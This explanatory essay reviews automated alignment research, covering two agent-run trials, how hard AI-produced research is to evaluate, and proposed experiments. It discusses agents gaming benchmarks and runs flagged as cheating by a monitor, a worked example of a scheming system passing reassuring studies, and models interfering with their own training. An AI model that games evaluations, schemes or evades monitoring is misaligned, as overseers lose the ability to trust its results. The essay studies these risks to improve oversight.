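Most 19th-century physicists believed that a substance called the aether carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues cite this as an example of a research mistake that was hard to spot, and they expect mistakes in AI-generated research to be even harder. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. There will be far more research to review, and some of the arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow.

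Experts made several misjudgments in the trials. The April team did not foresee every kind of gaming, and it expected many of the successful directions to fail. The August team found it hard to predict which benchmarks would produce fixes that generalised. Experiments corrected all of these misjudgments, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about mistakes that no available experiment would reveal, which neither trial could have detected.

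Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about empirical alignment research. It makes up much of the field and looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He thinks other kinds may be especially hard to evaluate. The two trials are clearly empirical. Wen and colleagues could still understand all the agents' methods, and understanding them took far less time than inventing them would have. In August, the agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they saw any results, and a second model checked the description against the code.

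In a comment quoted in *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, Pfau objects that agents exercise judgement throughout their work, not only in a separate stage that people can inspect. An agent that writes a large program decides dozens of times what to plot and which patterns are worth reporting. Most of these decisions probably matter little, but some matter a lot. In the August trial, for example, the threshold for an acceptable loss of ability determined whether the winning methods counted as harmless. Readers can question that threshold because the team published the drops in instruction-following. It would have been much harder to question if an agent had set it somewhere in the code and reported only that the models had passed.

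### How ten reassuring studies can mislead

Even if every study is sound on its own terms, people can combine them incorrectly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is not scheming, but that all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. An error in that theory would undermine all ten.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose the system is initially equally likely to be scheming or honest, and an honest system passes every study. Each study has a 20% chance of depending on a wrong assumption, in which case a scheming system passes too. Otherwise, the study has a 50% chance of catching a scheming system. A scheming system therefore passes any one study with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

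If each study has a separate assumption, a scheming system passes all ten with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Ten passes reduce the chance that the system is scheming from 50% to about 0.6%. If all ten share one assumption, a scheming system passes them all with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 20%, and the chance that it is scheming falls only to about 17%. A hundred more studies with the same assumption would barely change that figure.

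In practice nobody knows all the shared assumptions, and they can start to matter suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once. People could ask an agent to select a few key studies so that there is less to combine, but then they have to trust its selection.

The trials show how easily AI research becomes uniform. In August, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique. Starting five agents from five different human ideas made a jailbreak team's methods more varied at first, but the added variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Repeating a technique is harmless when a benchmark can show whether it works, but it would be a more serious problem when people have to weigh the body of evidence by judgement.

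Claude models also did nearly all the checking. They reviewed the literature, approved the code and looked for cheating, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted the audits and graded them. A blind spot shared by Claude models could therefore have affected several of the safeguards. There is no sign that this happened, and some of the benchmarks are scored by fixed rules instead of a model. Repeating the audits with another company's model, and having people grade a sample, would be an inexpensive way to look for such a blind spot.

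### When there is no safe second try

Bowkis and colleagues accept that science as a whole has progressed despite poor individual judgement, because researchers could test ideas and discard the wrong ones. Both trials depended on the same ability to test and discard. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and most failed without consequences. When the April method brought no clear benefit to Claude Sonnet 4, nobody was harmed and the team learned something about the method's limits.

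The August trial also included a small version of the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the gap in the Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so the result is not a held-out test. It is also not evidence about failures that the audit doesn't measure.

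The strength of this part of the argument depends on how misalignment would first appear. If small, recoverable incidents revealed that a system was misaligned, people could correct their methods from one generation to the next, as they do now. If the system behaved well until it was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, people would have learned little from the earlier successes. The trials can't settle which would happen, because their models were too weak for a mistake to be catastrophic.

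### Could weak-to-strong supervision open up ungraded problems?

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for its first trial partly because a solution might help with research that has no score. If agents found a method that worked in many fields, people could use it to train models to judge fuzzier work, such as research plans. People's imperfect ratings would replace the weak teacher's labels, and the trained model would ideally judge plans better than the people who rated them. A search could then use that model as its evaluator.

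It is hard to tell whether this has worked. Bowkis and colleagues point out that we can't measure how well an ability carries over to a task we can't grade. Calculating the PGR requires a ceiling, and the ceiling requires correct labels, which nobody has for research plans. In the April trial, one method did well on mathematics and made results worse on code, and the team knew this only because it had the answers for both. With research plans, a method that helped and one that did harm could look the same.

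Burns and colleagues also described two ways their setup may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may learn to reproduce human errors, whereas today's strong models may be less able to predict a weak model's errors. Today's models have also learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, and abilities beyond any human's might be harder to draw out. The April result makes Anthropic's hope worth pursuing in research, but a more convincing case would need a method that works without changes on many unfamiliar tasks and on much larger models.

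The main alternative is *scalable oversight*, which helps people judge work they could not judge alone. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about an answer until the judge needs to decide only one disputed point. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to using such methods for safety assessments. First, some of the smaller questions these methods produce will still be fuzzy, though the methods can help if those questions are easier than the original. Second, the answers will be probabilities with shared errors, which existing methods cannot combine well.

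### Experiments that would help

Most of the experiments that Bowkis and colleagues propose need a task that is hard to judge but has a known answer. They suggest two sources. One is work that experts can judge and non-experts can't, so that the non-experts play the part of people supervising a more capable system. The other is research that was completed after a model's training data ends, so that the model can't already know the result. With such tasks, researchers could do the following:

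- Give agents the notes and code from a half-finished project and compare how they continue it with what the human researchers did.
- Test whether agents can forecast sets of related events, which requires them to combine evidence with shared errors.
- Train models on different easy-to-grade tasks and measure which training best improves their judgement on the completed research.
- Give non-experts various kinds of AI assistance and measure how much closer their verdicts come to the experts'.

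They also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it showed. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its accuracy would be the score. People would then have less to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about. But a perfect score would mean only that the new studies preserved the original conclusions, including any wrong ones.

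Another proposal tests the reviewers. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with the help of other agents. Because the first team knows where the errors are, it can count how many the reviewers miss and which kinds. The August trial's monitor could be tested the same way, by planting a known number of cheating runs among the 1,601 to estimate how much cheating the 2.4% figure omits.
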